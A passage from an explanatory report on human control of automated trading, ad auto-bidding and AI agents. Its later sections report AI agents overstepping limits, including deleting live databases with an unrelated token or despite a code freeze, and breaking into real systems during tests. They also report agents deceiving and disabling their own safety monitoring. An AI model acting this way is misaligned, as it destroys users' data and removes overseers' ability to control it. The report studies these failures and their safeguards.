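| Knight | A marker with two meanings | 4 million trades | About 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Senior staff, from a growing position |
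| Two Sigma | Parameters of at least 14 models | Client trades | 21 months | At least $165 million (alleged) | The firm |

At both HanMag and Citigroup, the fault that made a check necessary also disabled the check, or at least coincided with something that did. HanMag's price range depended on the incorrect interest rate. Citigroup's value field and its warning about the basket's total both needed the same missing market data. Checks that looked like separate protections therefore shared the same errors. The risk screen that finally alerted Citigroup's trader worked because it used the bank's actual position.

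People noticed errors more readily from positions than from warnings. The 711 warnings at Citigroup and 97 e-mails at Knight did not prevent the losses. Citigroup's trader stopped to look only after seeing an unexpected number on a risk screen, knowing roughly what it should have been. Knight's managers also saw that a position was wrong, but they could not tell where it came from because the account combined positions from several sources.

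The time people had to intervene depended mostly on how fast the software acted. Citigroup's trader took six or seven times as long as HanMag's employee to stop the orders, but the bank survived easily because it was far larger and its algorithm was designed to sell slowly. Two Sigma had 21 months, but a faster stop button would not have helped because nobody knew there was anything to stop.

The HanMag and Citigroup cases seem to partly support having people enter fewer settings. The number of days in a year requires no judgement, and neither does choosing between two adjacent boxes on a screen. Deciding to sell $58 million of shares did require judgement, and the trader's decision was apparently sound, but he made an error when typing it in. People can stay in charge of a decision without typing it in themselves, and when they do type it, someone else or a system can check the entry.

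### Losses that stay private

These cases are a poor guide to how often automated trading goes wrong, because they became public after ruining a firm, disturbing a market or harming clients. According to the *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (2014) from South Korea's financial regulator, the FSC, algorithms accounted for about 40% of trading in KOSPI 200 options around the time of HanMag's collapse. Most of that trading presumably went as intended, and nobody investigated it. A larger firm could also have made HanMag's mistake, absorbed the loss and told no one outside the market.

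Investigations of large trading losses sometimes uncover smaller, earlier ones. According to the SEC's order, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a desk left test data in its system after a weekend exercise and used it to quote prices on Monday. Knight responded by changing that one system and adding a line to a checklist. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup had lost $2.7 million in 2018, when half of a paired trade failed to go through, and a minor amount in 2020, when a software change put price limits on the wrong orders.

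An earlier incident at Citigroup, in May 2021, apparently cost it nothing. Its software sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share, and had generated more than a million by the time staff stopped it. Months earlier, the business had asked for some duplicate checks to be switched off, and a bug had then also switched off the control against duplicate orders. The exchange noticed the problem first, because Citigroup's monitoring depended on alerts from the disabled control. With a different fault or a worse price, the incident might have caused losses like Knight's.

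The published cases are also selected by type, because regulators punish weak controls and fraud but not a careful volatility estimate that turns out to be wrong. A loss from such an estimate may appear only in the firm's own accounts. None of the four losses began with a bad view of the market, but that is weak evidence about how much money such views lose, which may well be more than all typing errors combined. None of the four involved an AI agent choosing its own steps, so they are evidence about agents only by analogy.

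### What traders still decide

On the morning of the error, Citigroup's trader decided within about ten minutes how much of the client's trade to offset, which index to use, and which algorithm to send the trade through. The software worked out the 349 orders and when to send each piece. This example covers one desk on one day, and no systematic survey shows how common it is to divide decisions between trader and software this way.

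Whitehouse interviewed several practitioners for *Human judgement still king in a world of algorithmic trades* after the market crash of March 2020. Steve Sosnick, who had managed an automated options market-making model for about 20 years, said that successful algorithms "need to be tweaked constantly". He thought a shock outside a model's normal range forced people to re-examine the assumptions behind its algorithms, but did not make the algorithms useless. Ray Ross of BMO Capital Markets gave an example from that month. US exchanges held special auctions to restart the market after emergency trading halts, and many algorithms seem to have stayed out, probably because nobody had programmed them for such an event.

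These recollections date from 2020 and come from a few people who work with algorithms. Automation has advanced since. Citigroup's internal records are more precise and less favorable. In 2020, auditors found that its share-derivatives business, which included the desk behind the 2022 error, relied on 87 spreadsheets and similar tools worldwide for pricing, booking and other key work. The auditors tested 31 controls, 28 of them manual, and rated only 61% of the controls effective.

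Between January 2020 and February 2021, the bank's equity derivatives traders also changed their own limits about 985 times, or roughly three times per trading day. These limits capped the size of the quotes that an automated system could send to clients. Only 31 of the changes raised a limit. All of them needed a risk committee's approval, but none received it because the traders did not know they had to ask.

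## What do advertisers still decide when software sets every bid?

An advertiser's bidding software, like a trading desk's quoting software, works from a few settings. It competes in auctions, each for the chance to show one person an ad. In a *second-price* auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. Economists call this kind of auction truthful because bidders can't increase their profit by bidding more or less than the ad is worth to them. In a *first-price* auction, the winner pays their own bid, so bidders have a reason to bid less than the ad is worth.

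If an advertiser will pay $50 for a sale, an ad with a 2% chance of producing one is worth $1:

bid = target cost per sale × predicted chance of a sale = $50 × 2% = $1

The advertiser supplies the $50, and the platform's model predicts the 2%, which varies from person to person. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, describes an older way of working in which advertisers entered roughly one bid for each group of keywords.

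### From a target to a bid

Under the basic rule, no sale may cost more than $50. Google's Target CPA bids higher because $50 is its target for the average cost per sale.

Aggarwal and colleagues set out the general problem. Each auction has a predicted chance of a sale, v, and a price for winning it, p. The software chooses which auctions to win to maximize expected sales. Total spending must not exceed either the budget or the expected sales multiplied by the target, T.

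Each condition has a *shadow price*, the number of extra sales that relaxing it by one dollar would bring. Call it k for the budget and m for the target. Winning an auction adds v expected sales. It also uses p dollars of budget, which could have bought kp sales elsewhere, and p − Tv dollars of the room under the target, which could have bought m(p − Tv). The auction is worth winning if

v > kp + m(p − Tv)

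or, after collecting the terms in p, if p is below v(1 + mT)/(k + m). In a second-price auction, p is the highest rival bid. The software therefore wins exactly the auctions it wants by bidding

v(1 + mT)/(k + m)

When the budget is large enough not to matter, k is zero and the bid becomes v(T + 1/m), which is higher than the basic rule's bid of Tv. Cheap wins lower the average cost, so the software buys expensive ones too while staying within the target.

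The effect on profit can be severe. Suppose there are 4,000 auctions, each with a 2% chance of a sale. The highest rival bid is 40 cents in the first thousand auctions, 80 cents in the second, $1.20 in the third and $1.60 in the fourth. Each sale earns the advertiser $50 before advertising costs.

| Target | Expected sales | Spending | Cost of the dearest sales | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
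| $20 | 20 | $400 | $20 each | $600 |
| $30 | 40 | $1,200 | $40 each | $800 |
| $40 | 60 | $2,400 | $60 each | $600 |
| $50 | 80 | $4,000 | $80 each | $0 |

An advertiser who sets a target average cost of $50 per sale because a sale is worth $50 makes no profit. The last 20 sales cost $80 each, but a report of the average cost doesn't show this. The best target here is $30, which nobody could work out from the value of a sale alone, because it also depends on rivals' bids. Software could maximise profit directly, but Aggarwal and colleagues note that advertisers would then have to state what each sale is worth in money, which many find hard.

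If the budget runs out first, m is zero, the bid is v/k, and the target has no effect. With $1,200 to spend in the example, the software buys the same 40 sales whether the target is $40 or $50. The target can start to matter when the budget is raised, which may surprise an advertiser who had reasonably concluded that it didn't. On 17 August 2026, Google began changing how it bids for campaigns limited by budget, and warned that those with targets might see temporary swings in performance. The same target may therefore produce different bids from one month to the next.

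The software has to estimate k and m from past auctions and update them as it goes. In one method from the survey, it compares each payment with the average budget per auction. If the payment is higher, the software raises the budget's shadow price, which lowers its next bids. When auctions follow a stable random pattern, the total shortfall from the best possible result grows only with the square root of the number of auctions, so the average loss per auction becomes tiny over many auctions. However, results like this take v as given and don't account for wrong predictions. The formula also fails in first-price auctions, which Google's ad exchange adopted in 2019.

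### What Google and Meta leave to the advertiser

Meta's equivalent products are called Advantage+. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), most practitioners ignore a distinction in Meta's branding: "Advantage" features widen a choice that a person has made, while "Advantage+" features replace it. The advertiser still supplies an objective, a budget, a country, and the images and text.

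| Decision | Google, with Target CPA | Meta, with Advantage+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | An average cost per conversion | Optional: a cost cap, a bid cap or a minimum return |
| Budget | The advertiser sets it | The advertiser sets it for the whole campaign |
| What counts as success | The conversions the advertiser includes | Sales, app installs or leads |
| Exclusions | Devices, among others | Location and minimum age are firm; most audience choices are suggestions |

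Advertisers who know what different sales are worth can give Google those values and set a target return on spending. They can also correct the data the software learns from and the forecasts it uses to bid. Google Ads has a data exclusion tool, which makes the bidding software ignore days when conversion tracking failed, and a seasonality adjustment, which changes the expected conversion rate during short events. If a shop expects a three-day sale to raise its conversion rate by half, the 2% conversion rate becomes 3% and the $1 bid becomes $1.50. Like the options trader's volatility estimate, the shop's forecast affects every price the software sets.

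Google and Meta both discourage limits on individual bids. Google warns that these limits can stop its software from meeting the advertiser's target, and offers them only for strategies that can cover several campaigns. Even with those strategies, the software may bid below the advertiser's minimum. Meta offers four bidding strategies and recommends the one without a cap.

Meta has also been limiting what advertisers can exclude. In January 2025 it stopped them from excluding people by detailed interests, citing 22% better performance without such exclusions. Excluding a single placement, such as search results, at campaign level now takes the whole campaign out of Advantage+. In August 2026 Meta told some advertisers that it would remove the placement option from ad sets (the groups of ads within a campaign). Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* that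 advertisers would also lose the choice of platforms, though Meta had given no date.

Advertisers can now be less sure that the ad they approved is the one that runs. Meta's tools can translate an ad, add links to it or generate new images after the advertiser has uploaded it. Under terms that took effect on 30 October 2026, advertisers are "solely responsible" for the results, even when Meta switched the features on itself. Rijo (2026), in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, drawing on a report in Adweek, notes that the earlier wording covered tools the advertiser had chosen to use. Agencies complained of changes they never requested, and one, Exverus, pulled running ads to remove the changes. An advertiser who wants to approve every version has to keep finding and switching off the features in each campaign.

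### How far Meta's plan has gone

The Wall Street Journal first reported that Meta wanted to fully automate advertising by the end of 2026. According to Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*, a business would submit a budget and a product image or web address, and Meta's AI would do the rest. But the system would only "offer suggestions on budget", according to a passage quoted by Social Media Today.

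By October 2026 Meta had released or announced most parts of the original plan. It had opened an AI assistant to all advertisers and promised to add campaign planning and creation during the year, according to MediaPost's *Meta Rolls Out AI Business Assistant To All Advertisers, Agencies*. Hale's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026) describes tools announced in June that would leave advertisers to provide only context and guidance. *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026), in the Brazilian trade publication Meio & Mensagem, describes October's additions, which let advertisers create a campaign by conversation and describe an audience in ordinary language. According to Hutchinson's *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (2026), the assistant was also gaining the ability to generate creative material, update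 targeting and change an ad's budget. Letting the assistant change budgets goes further than the original plan.

Other companies' software can run campaigns too. In April, Meta (2026) introduced a command-line tool that can run unattended in scripts. In July, Meta (2026) described a connection that lets outside AI agents set up the experiments that measure whether ads work. An agent could then choose the ads, spend the money and test its own results.

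Meta can automate nearly all the work inside a campaign, but someone still has to start it with an objective and a budget. It is much less clear how many advertisers hand over everything else. A small shop with no marketing staff may be glad to, but a bank or a drug company probably can't, because it has to check every claim in an ad.

### When each sale counts twice

If a fault makes an online shop record every sale twice, the prediction model learns from those records and estimates a 4% chance of a sale when the true chance is 2%. The bid rises from $1 to $2, which is 4% of the shop's $50 target cost per sale. At that price, 50 ads cost $100 and bring in one sale on average. The report shows two sales at $50 each, so the shop appears to be on target when it is actually paying $100 per sale.

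In a second-price auction, the shop would at first pay less than it bids. But software that aims for an average cost keeps buying until the recorded average reaches $50, so the true cost still reaches $100 if enough ad slots are for sale. The software adjusts its bids using the recorded cost, so it can't detect the error in that record.

The fault will also look like success, because higher bids win more auctions. Recorded sales will more than double while the recorded cost per sale stays on target, so a marketing manager may well raise the budget. If the duplicates affect only sales on phones, the software will value phone ads at twice their worth and move money to them from better ads.

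An ordinary choice of settings can cause orders to be counted twice. Google's bidding software learns from every action that the advertiser includes in the "Conversions" column, and a shop might include both the tag on its order-confirmation page and the same orders uploaded from its sales system. The simplest check is to count orders in the shop's own accounts, which don't depend on the tag. If the accounts show 100 orders and the platform shows 200, somebody should check the tag before changing the target.

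### Evidence from real campaigns

When Meta launched Advantage+ shopping campaigns in August 2022, it reported 15 A/B tests in which the automated campaigns had a 12% lower cost per purchase than advertisers' usual campaigns. A/B tests make the comparison useful, but there were only 15 of them, Meta was selling the product, and the usual campaigns may have been poor.

A lower cost per recorded purchase also doesn't show that the ads caused more purchases, because software can lower that figure by showing ads to people who were about to buy anyway. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis tested this at eBay in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015). When eBay stopped paying for ads on searches that included its own name, free search results replaced 99.5% of the lost clicks. Bidding software that counted purchases by those visitors as conversions would have rated the ads highly.

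Meta once let advertisers cap the share of their budget that went to existing customers, which partly protected them from paying for sales they would have made anyway. The new campaign structure has no equivalent. A lift test is a better defence, because it withholds the ads from a random group and compares that group's purchases with everyone else's. Meta claims that advertisers earn $4.13 per dollar spent, but PPC Land (2026) points out that this is an average over more than a million campaigns. An average cannot show what would have happened without the ads.

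Sometimes the software spends badly. *Meta's 'set it and forget it' AI ad tools are misfiring and blowing through cash* (The Verge, 2024) reported that an agency's automated campaigns used about three-quarters of two clients' daily budgets within hours on Valentine's Day, at roughly ten times the usual price per view. Facebook advertisers had a similar problem in April 2023. The daily budget limited the loss to one day's money but didn't limit the price. A bid cap probably would have, but both platforms advise against that kind of limit.

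### Who sees the ads

Bidding software also determines who sees an ad, often in ways nobody chose. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and set it to reach men and women equally. Over 20% more men than women saw it. Lack of interest doesn't explain the gap, because women who saw the ad were more likely to click on it. Other advertisers, such as retailers, were bidding more for young women, which made them more expensive to reach, so software set to find cheap views showed the ad to more men.

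Predictions can also skew who sees an ad. *Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) describes job ads run on Facebook with identical targeting. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. The platform has changed a lot since both studies, but the problem has continued in some form. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) reports that Meta showed ads promoting for-profit colleges to relatively more Black users than comparable ads promoting public colleges.

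Skewed delivery also affects a decision that advertisers think they have kept, which is choosing between two ads. Braun and Schwartz, in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong* (2025), call the problem *divergent delivery*: during a test, the platform shows each ad to the people it expects to respond to that ad. The two audiences then differ, and the result mixes the effect of the ad with the effect of who saw it. It can even reverse the order, as in this invented example:

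| | Response of younger people | Response of older people | Share of audience that is older | Overall response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ad A | 2% | 6% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Ad B | 1% | 5% | 80% | 4.2% |

Ad A does better with both groups, but ad B comes out ahead in the test. An advertiser who then uses B's message on a billboard or in a shop window has picked the weaker one.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, including Meta researchers, replied in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025). They compared more than 3,000 lift tests with more than 180,000 A/B tests and found balanced audiences in the lift tests and unbalanced ones in the A/B tests. They consider the imbalance intentional, since an A/B test predicts how each ad will perform when the platform delivers it as usual. That is a fair answer for an advertiser who only wants to know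 which ad to keep running on Meta, but it doesn't help one who wants to learn what customers like.

### A seller that also bids

Google and Meta usually run the software that bids for the ads they sell. In the example with 4,000 auctions, the advertiser did best with a target of $30, which earned the platform $1,200. A target of $50 earned the platform $4,000 and the advertiser nothing. This can happen without any cheating, because when the target is what limits spending, the platform's revenue is the target multiplied by the expected number of sales. Google's recommended target starts from what the advertiser has recently been paying, so Google may recommend too high a target to an advertiser who has been overpaying.

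The platform also predicts the value of each ad, which a bidder in an ordinary auction would keep private. Aggarwal and colleagues report that much of the research on auction design assumes the seller knows these values. A seller who knows them could set each bidder's minimum price just below the most that bidder would pay. In the surveyed models, such prices can make the overall market more efficient, but a bidder may pay more.

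Sellers can change the auction as well. In August 2024, a US federal court found in *United States v. Google* that Google had raised the price of text ads on its search pages through adjustments that advertisers struggled to distinguish from ordinary price changes. Google argued that the ads had also improved. Setting a target for average cost gives advertisers some protection. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) cites earlier work by Mehta and Perlroth in which a profit-seeking advertiser may prefer to submit a target if it fears that the seller will change the rules later. If the price then rises, the advertiser loses sales but its average cost stays the same.

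Platforms mainly reply that automation gets better results, and Meta offers its 12% and 22% figures as evidence. No person could set a separate bid for every auction, and a platform whose advertisers lose money will eventually lose those advertisers. Independent firms can also supply bidding software, as Aggarwal and colleagues point out, though these firms lack much of the platform's data. The platforms' argument is convincing for individual bids but weaker for the target, because the platform can gain from a target that is too high and the advertiser may never notice.

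### When a false number pays

Advertisers also have a reason to mislead the software, because entering a false budget or target can sometimes get them more. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove this for both first-price and second-price auctions. In their example, two advertisers with budgets of 20 and 49 compete for four groups of searches. The first advertiser values the groups at 2.1, 40, 30 and 20, and the second values them at 1, 20, 25 and 100. If both report honestly, the first advertiser may win only the first two groups, worth 42.1 to it, and pay about 19.

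If the first advertiser instead reports a budget of 10, it wins the first three groups, worth 72.1, and pays 10. Its software now bids the full value for every group, so the third and fourth groups together would cost the second advertiser 50, one more than its budget. The second advertiser's software therefore bids to win only the fourth group and lowers its other bids, which lets the first advertiser win more and pay less.

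The gain is uncertain, because the honest budget of 20 could also have led to the better outcome. The false budget only rules out the worse one. More generally, bidding programs that react to one another can reach different outcomes from the same settings, and Aggarwal and colleagues describe a case with three bidders in which the programs may never settle. An advertiser would have to know a lot about its rivals to exploit this. Alimohammadi and colleagues find that the incentive to misreport weakens when competition is intense for every search.

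## How does one instruction go wrong when AI agents carry it out?

A bidding program with the wrong target pays too much for ads, but it can only bid. An AI agent chooses what kind of action to take. The person describes a result, and the agent decides whether to edit a file, send a message or delete a database to achieve it. It also has to interpret the instruction. A target of $50 means the same thing in every auction, but the meaning of "tidy this up" depends on who wrote it and what they had in mind. Mirsky and colleagues point out that someone may authorise an agent to gather information and still expect to make the consequential decisions themselves.

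An instruction can fail because its wording is ambiguous, it rests on a false premise, the agent has more access than the task needs, or later steps build on an early mistake. Real incidents often combine several of these causes.

### Ambiguous wording

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on code, and copies may exist both on the user's computer and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies. Another user typed "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster, though that job could have belonged to someone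 else.

A clearer instruction, for example one that gave the job's number, would have helped in both cases. But people rarely notice that an instruction is ambiguous when they write it, because they already know which job they mean. Showing the user the list of branches before deleting them would have been more reliable.

An automated check is less reliable here because it has to interpret the same words. The AI classifier that can replace approval prompts in Claude Code let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history, which the user never mentioned.

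### A false premise

In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models received a clear but false instruction that they were in a simulation. A configuration error had in fact connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems in four incidents. The same false premise made every later attack look harmless.

Anthropic still judged the models' actions misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It also found that the models never departed from their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop.

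A narrower permission would have helped, because models with no route to the internet could not have reached a real company, whatever the people running the tests believed. Trying to open an outside website before each test takes seconds and would also have exposed the error. Clearer wording would not have helped, because the people running the tests believed what they wrote.

### More access than the task needs

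In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software to car-rental companies. According to the founder's account in VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, the agent was working on a test copy of the system when its login details failed. It found a token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* reports that the token had broad permissions and that the volume's backups were lost too.

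OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding customers' reservations from payment records, calendars and emails, which it expected to take weeks. HanMag's program ruined the firm through tens of thousands of trades over 143 seconds, but a single command did the damage at PocketOS, so there was no series of errors for anyone to interrupt.

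The OECD's summary attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, but a better description of the task would have helped only if it had mentioned a token that nobody expected the agent to find. A token that worked only on the test copy would have prevented the deletion. An account in the AI Incident Database also recommends a confirmation step that the agent cannot complete by itself, and backups stored elsewhere. With separate backups, the agent would still have deleted the database, but PocketOS might have lost hours of data instead of months.

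An earlier case shows that a clear instruction may not be enough on its own. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was on the ninth day of building an app with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. He had ordered a freeze, which Tom's Hardware quotes as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent still deleted the live database, including records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

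Lemkin could hardly have worded the freeze more clearly, but it was only text for the agent to read, so it was at best a soft limit. Removing the agent's permission to change the live database would have made it a hard limit.

### An early mistake

Alexey Grigorev was using an AI agent and Terraform to move a website onto infrastructure that another site already used. Terraform creates and removes cloud resources and records what it manages in a file, but that file was missing. According to The Blaze, Grigorev uploaded it when he noticed it was missing, expecting the agent to use it to fix the problem. The agent had been deleting files one by one, then announced that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command instead.

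That command removes whatever the file lists, so once the file was back in place, it deleted everything the file tracked. The agent was still carrying out a clean-up that had made sense only before the upload, when the command would have had little to remove.

Grigorev could have told the agent to stop and start again from the restored file, but he would have needed to know what it was about to do. Forbidding all deletions would have been awkward, since moving a website usually involves some. A check before anything is deleted fits this case best, because Terraform can list what it is going to destroy, and anyone who read the list would probably have recognised the other site.

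### Near misses at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger near miss. During a long session inside the company, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the small units that a computing cluster divides its work into. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

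Anthropic doesn't report what the employee had asked for, so we can't tell whether a better instruction would have prevented the attempt. Permission to stop only the processes that the session had started probably would have prevented it. The automated check worked, and a human check looks less promising given how people performed in Anthropic's trial of approval prompts. However, Anthropic was promoting the classifier, and a list of commands the classifier blocked can't include the ones it missed.

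In another near miss, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. This mistake was easier to check for than the one with "clean up old branches", because "read-only" set an exact limit to compare the role against. Precise instructions can help in this way even when the agent doesn't follow them.

Nobody knows how common such events are. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overreached and deceived. No agent in these cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all. But in October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI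 says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). METR also counts only what an agent did knowingly as overreach, which leaves out honest mistakes like choosing the wrong job. Monitoring that catches a deletion afterwards is also of limited use if the backups are gone.

### A hundred steps at 99%

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance that all 100 steps of a task succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

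| Reliability per step | All of 100 steps succeed | All of 1,000 steps succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

The formula assumes that one error ruins the whole task, but agents can notice and repair errors. A coding agent that breaks something may see a test fail and try again. If it repairs nine in ten errors before they matter, 99% reliability per step is effectively 99.9%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. To make these repairs, the agent needs an accurate measure of its progress and a way to undo the step. PocketOS's agent, for example, had no way to restore the deleted volume.

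Failures aren't independent either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. METR runs each task six times. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every run, it would have succeeded every time or failed every time on only about 3% of the tasks.

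This clustering makes long chains more likely to succeed than the formula implies. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk of error and the other half carry a 2% risk at each step. Average reliability per step is still 99%, but 57% of 100-step tasks now succeed instead of 37%. However, retrying helps less, because some tasks fail every time. Three independent attempts, each with an even chance of success, would produce at least one success 88% of the time. With METR's pattern, and even odds on the mixed third, the figure is about 63%.

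### How long a task can agents finish?

METR usually measures an agent by its *50% time horizon*, the human working time needed for a task that the agent has an even chance of completing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this horizon doubled about every four months in METR's original chart. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tests contained too few long tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from an updated test with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

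The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the human experts took. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Work inside companies also looks different from the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR did not measure those lengths itself, but it did find that agents do worse on messier tasks.

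METR's original tasks are self-contained and well specified, and software can score them, so they mostly exclude the problems that led to the deleted branches and databases. A longer time horizon is good evidence that agents make fewer errors in a chain of steps, or repair more of them, but much weaker evidence that they can tell what somebody meant by "old". Agents did worse on the newer, open-ended tasks, which come closer to testing judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

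### Do teams of agents multiply errors?

An agent can also pass part of its task to other agents. In Claude Code, the first agent's request then appears where a user's instruction would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised to anything monitoring the second agent. If the first agent misread the user, the second agent treats that misreading as its instruction. Anthropic's classifier therefore reviews the request at the handoff, while it can still compare the request with what the user asked for.

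*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and task. The last column below is calculated from the paper's success rates.

| Structure | Success rate | Error amplification in the paper | Failed tasks relative to one agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Separate agents, results combined unchecked | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
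| Agents that debate one another | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| A central agent that checks the others | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| A central agent plus some debate | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The 17.2 figure estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. It can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because a single agent already failed 53% of the time and no team could fail even twice as often. For failed tasks, Kim and colleagues put the ratio at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and their average success rates imply a slightly lower ratio. (The paper labels those averages as covering six sets of tasks, but the single agent's 46.6% success rate is its average over four of them. Over all six, it is 45.5%.) Once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification did not significantly predict success.

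The kind of task mattered far more. On financial analysis, a team with a central agent succeeded 63% of the time, against 35% for a single agent, because different agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Crafting a wall takes three steps, and the teams used up their effort dividing those steps among agents. Every arrangement had the same total limit on text, so each agent in a team could use less than an agent working alone. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest available.

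Factual errors fell by 23% on average in the three kinds of team whose agents reviewed one another's work, and rose by about 5% where no agent did. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple explanation of why checking helps. If n agents each do one part of a job, each part goes wrong with probability p, and any bad part spoils the result, then the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. A checker that catches a share d of the errors lowers that limit to n(1 − d) times. With four agents, it would have to catch three-quarters of the errors to bring the limit down to the failure rate of a single agent. The paper notes that the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 measure something different, so they neither confirm nor refute the formula.

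Later experiments support the weaker finding that adding agents often doesn't help, but not the 17.2 figure itself. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that larger teams were no more consistent from one run to the next than smaller ones. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to an error and combines the results to predict how far errors will spread. Experiments with different models and workflows support its predictions of which teams spread errors more than others.

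When the first agent in a team gets a wrong instruction, the error can spread to the others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a traceable error in the first agent's instructions and counted how many other agents adopted it. In a chain of agents, the error advanced one agent at a time. Where agents hear from several others, repetition makes the error more convincing. If each mention has a 30% chance of persuading an agent, three mentions have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³), even if all three come from the same source.

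Stronger models may not solve this. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models reached almost total consensus and corrected very few errors, while small ones stayed more independent. It suggests that capable models write more persuasive justifications, which makes other agents more likely to defer to them.

The way a team of agents is organized can limit the harm from some failures. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes agents that post findings to a shared store and cite the ones they use, with no central agent assigning work. Performance kept improving as the team grew to 128 agents, and adding an agent that failed at every step did little harm because it posted nothing. An agent that confidently posts a false finding would be harder for this design to handle, as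 would an instruction that misleads all 128 agents.

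## Can a person usefully approve each action?

PocketOS lost its database to a single command, which a developer could have refused if they had seen it first. Asking for approval before every action is the most direct way to give people that chance. The case for it is strong in principle, because the person is asked before any damage is done and knows what the instruction meant, which is what Claude Code's classifier most often gets wrong. Testing an agent in advance is no substitute. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers build agents to choose their own steps, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions beforehand. Someone therefore has to judge the actions while the agent works.

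All this assumes that people read the prompts and can tell a bad action from a good one.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers. They did coding work in an environment built for the study, approving or refusing an AI agent's commands. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command, and the research vendor running the sessions recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

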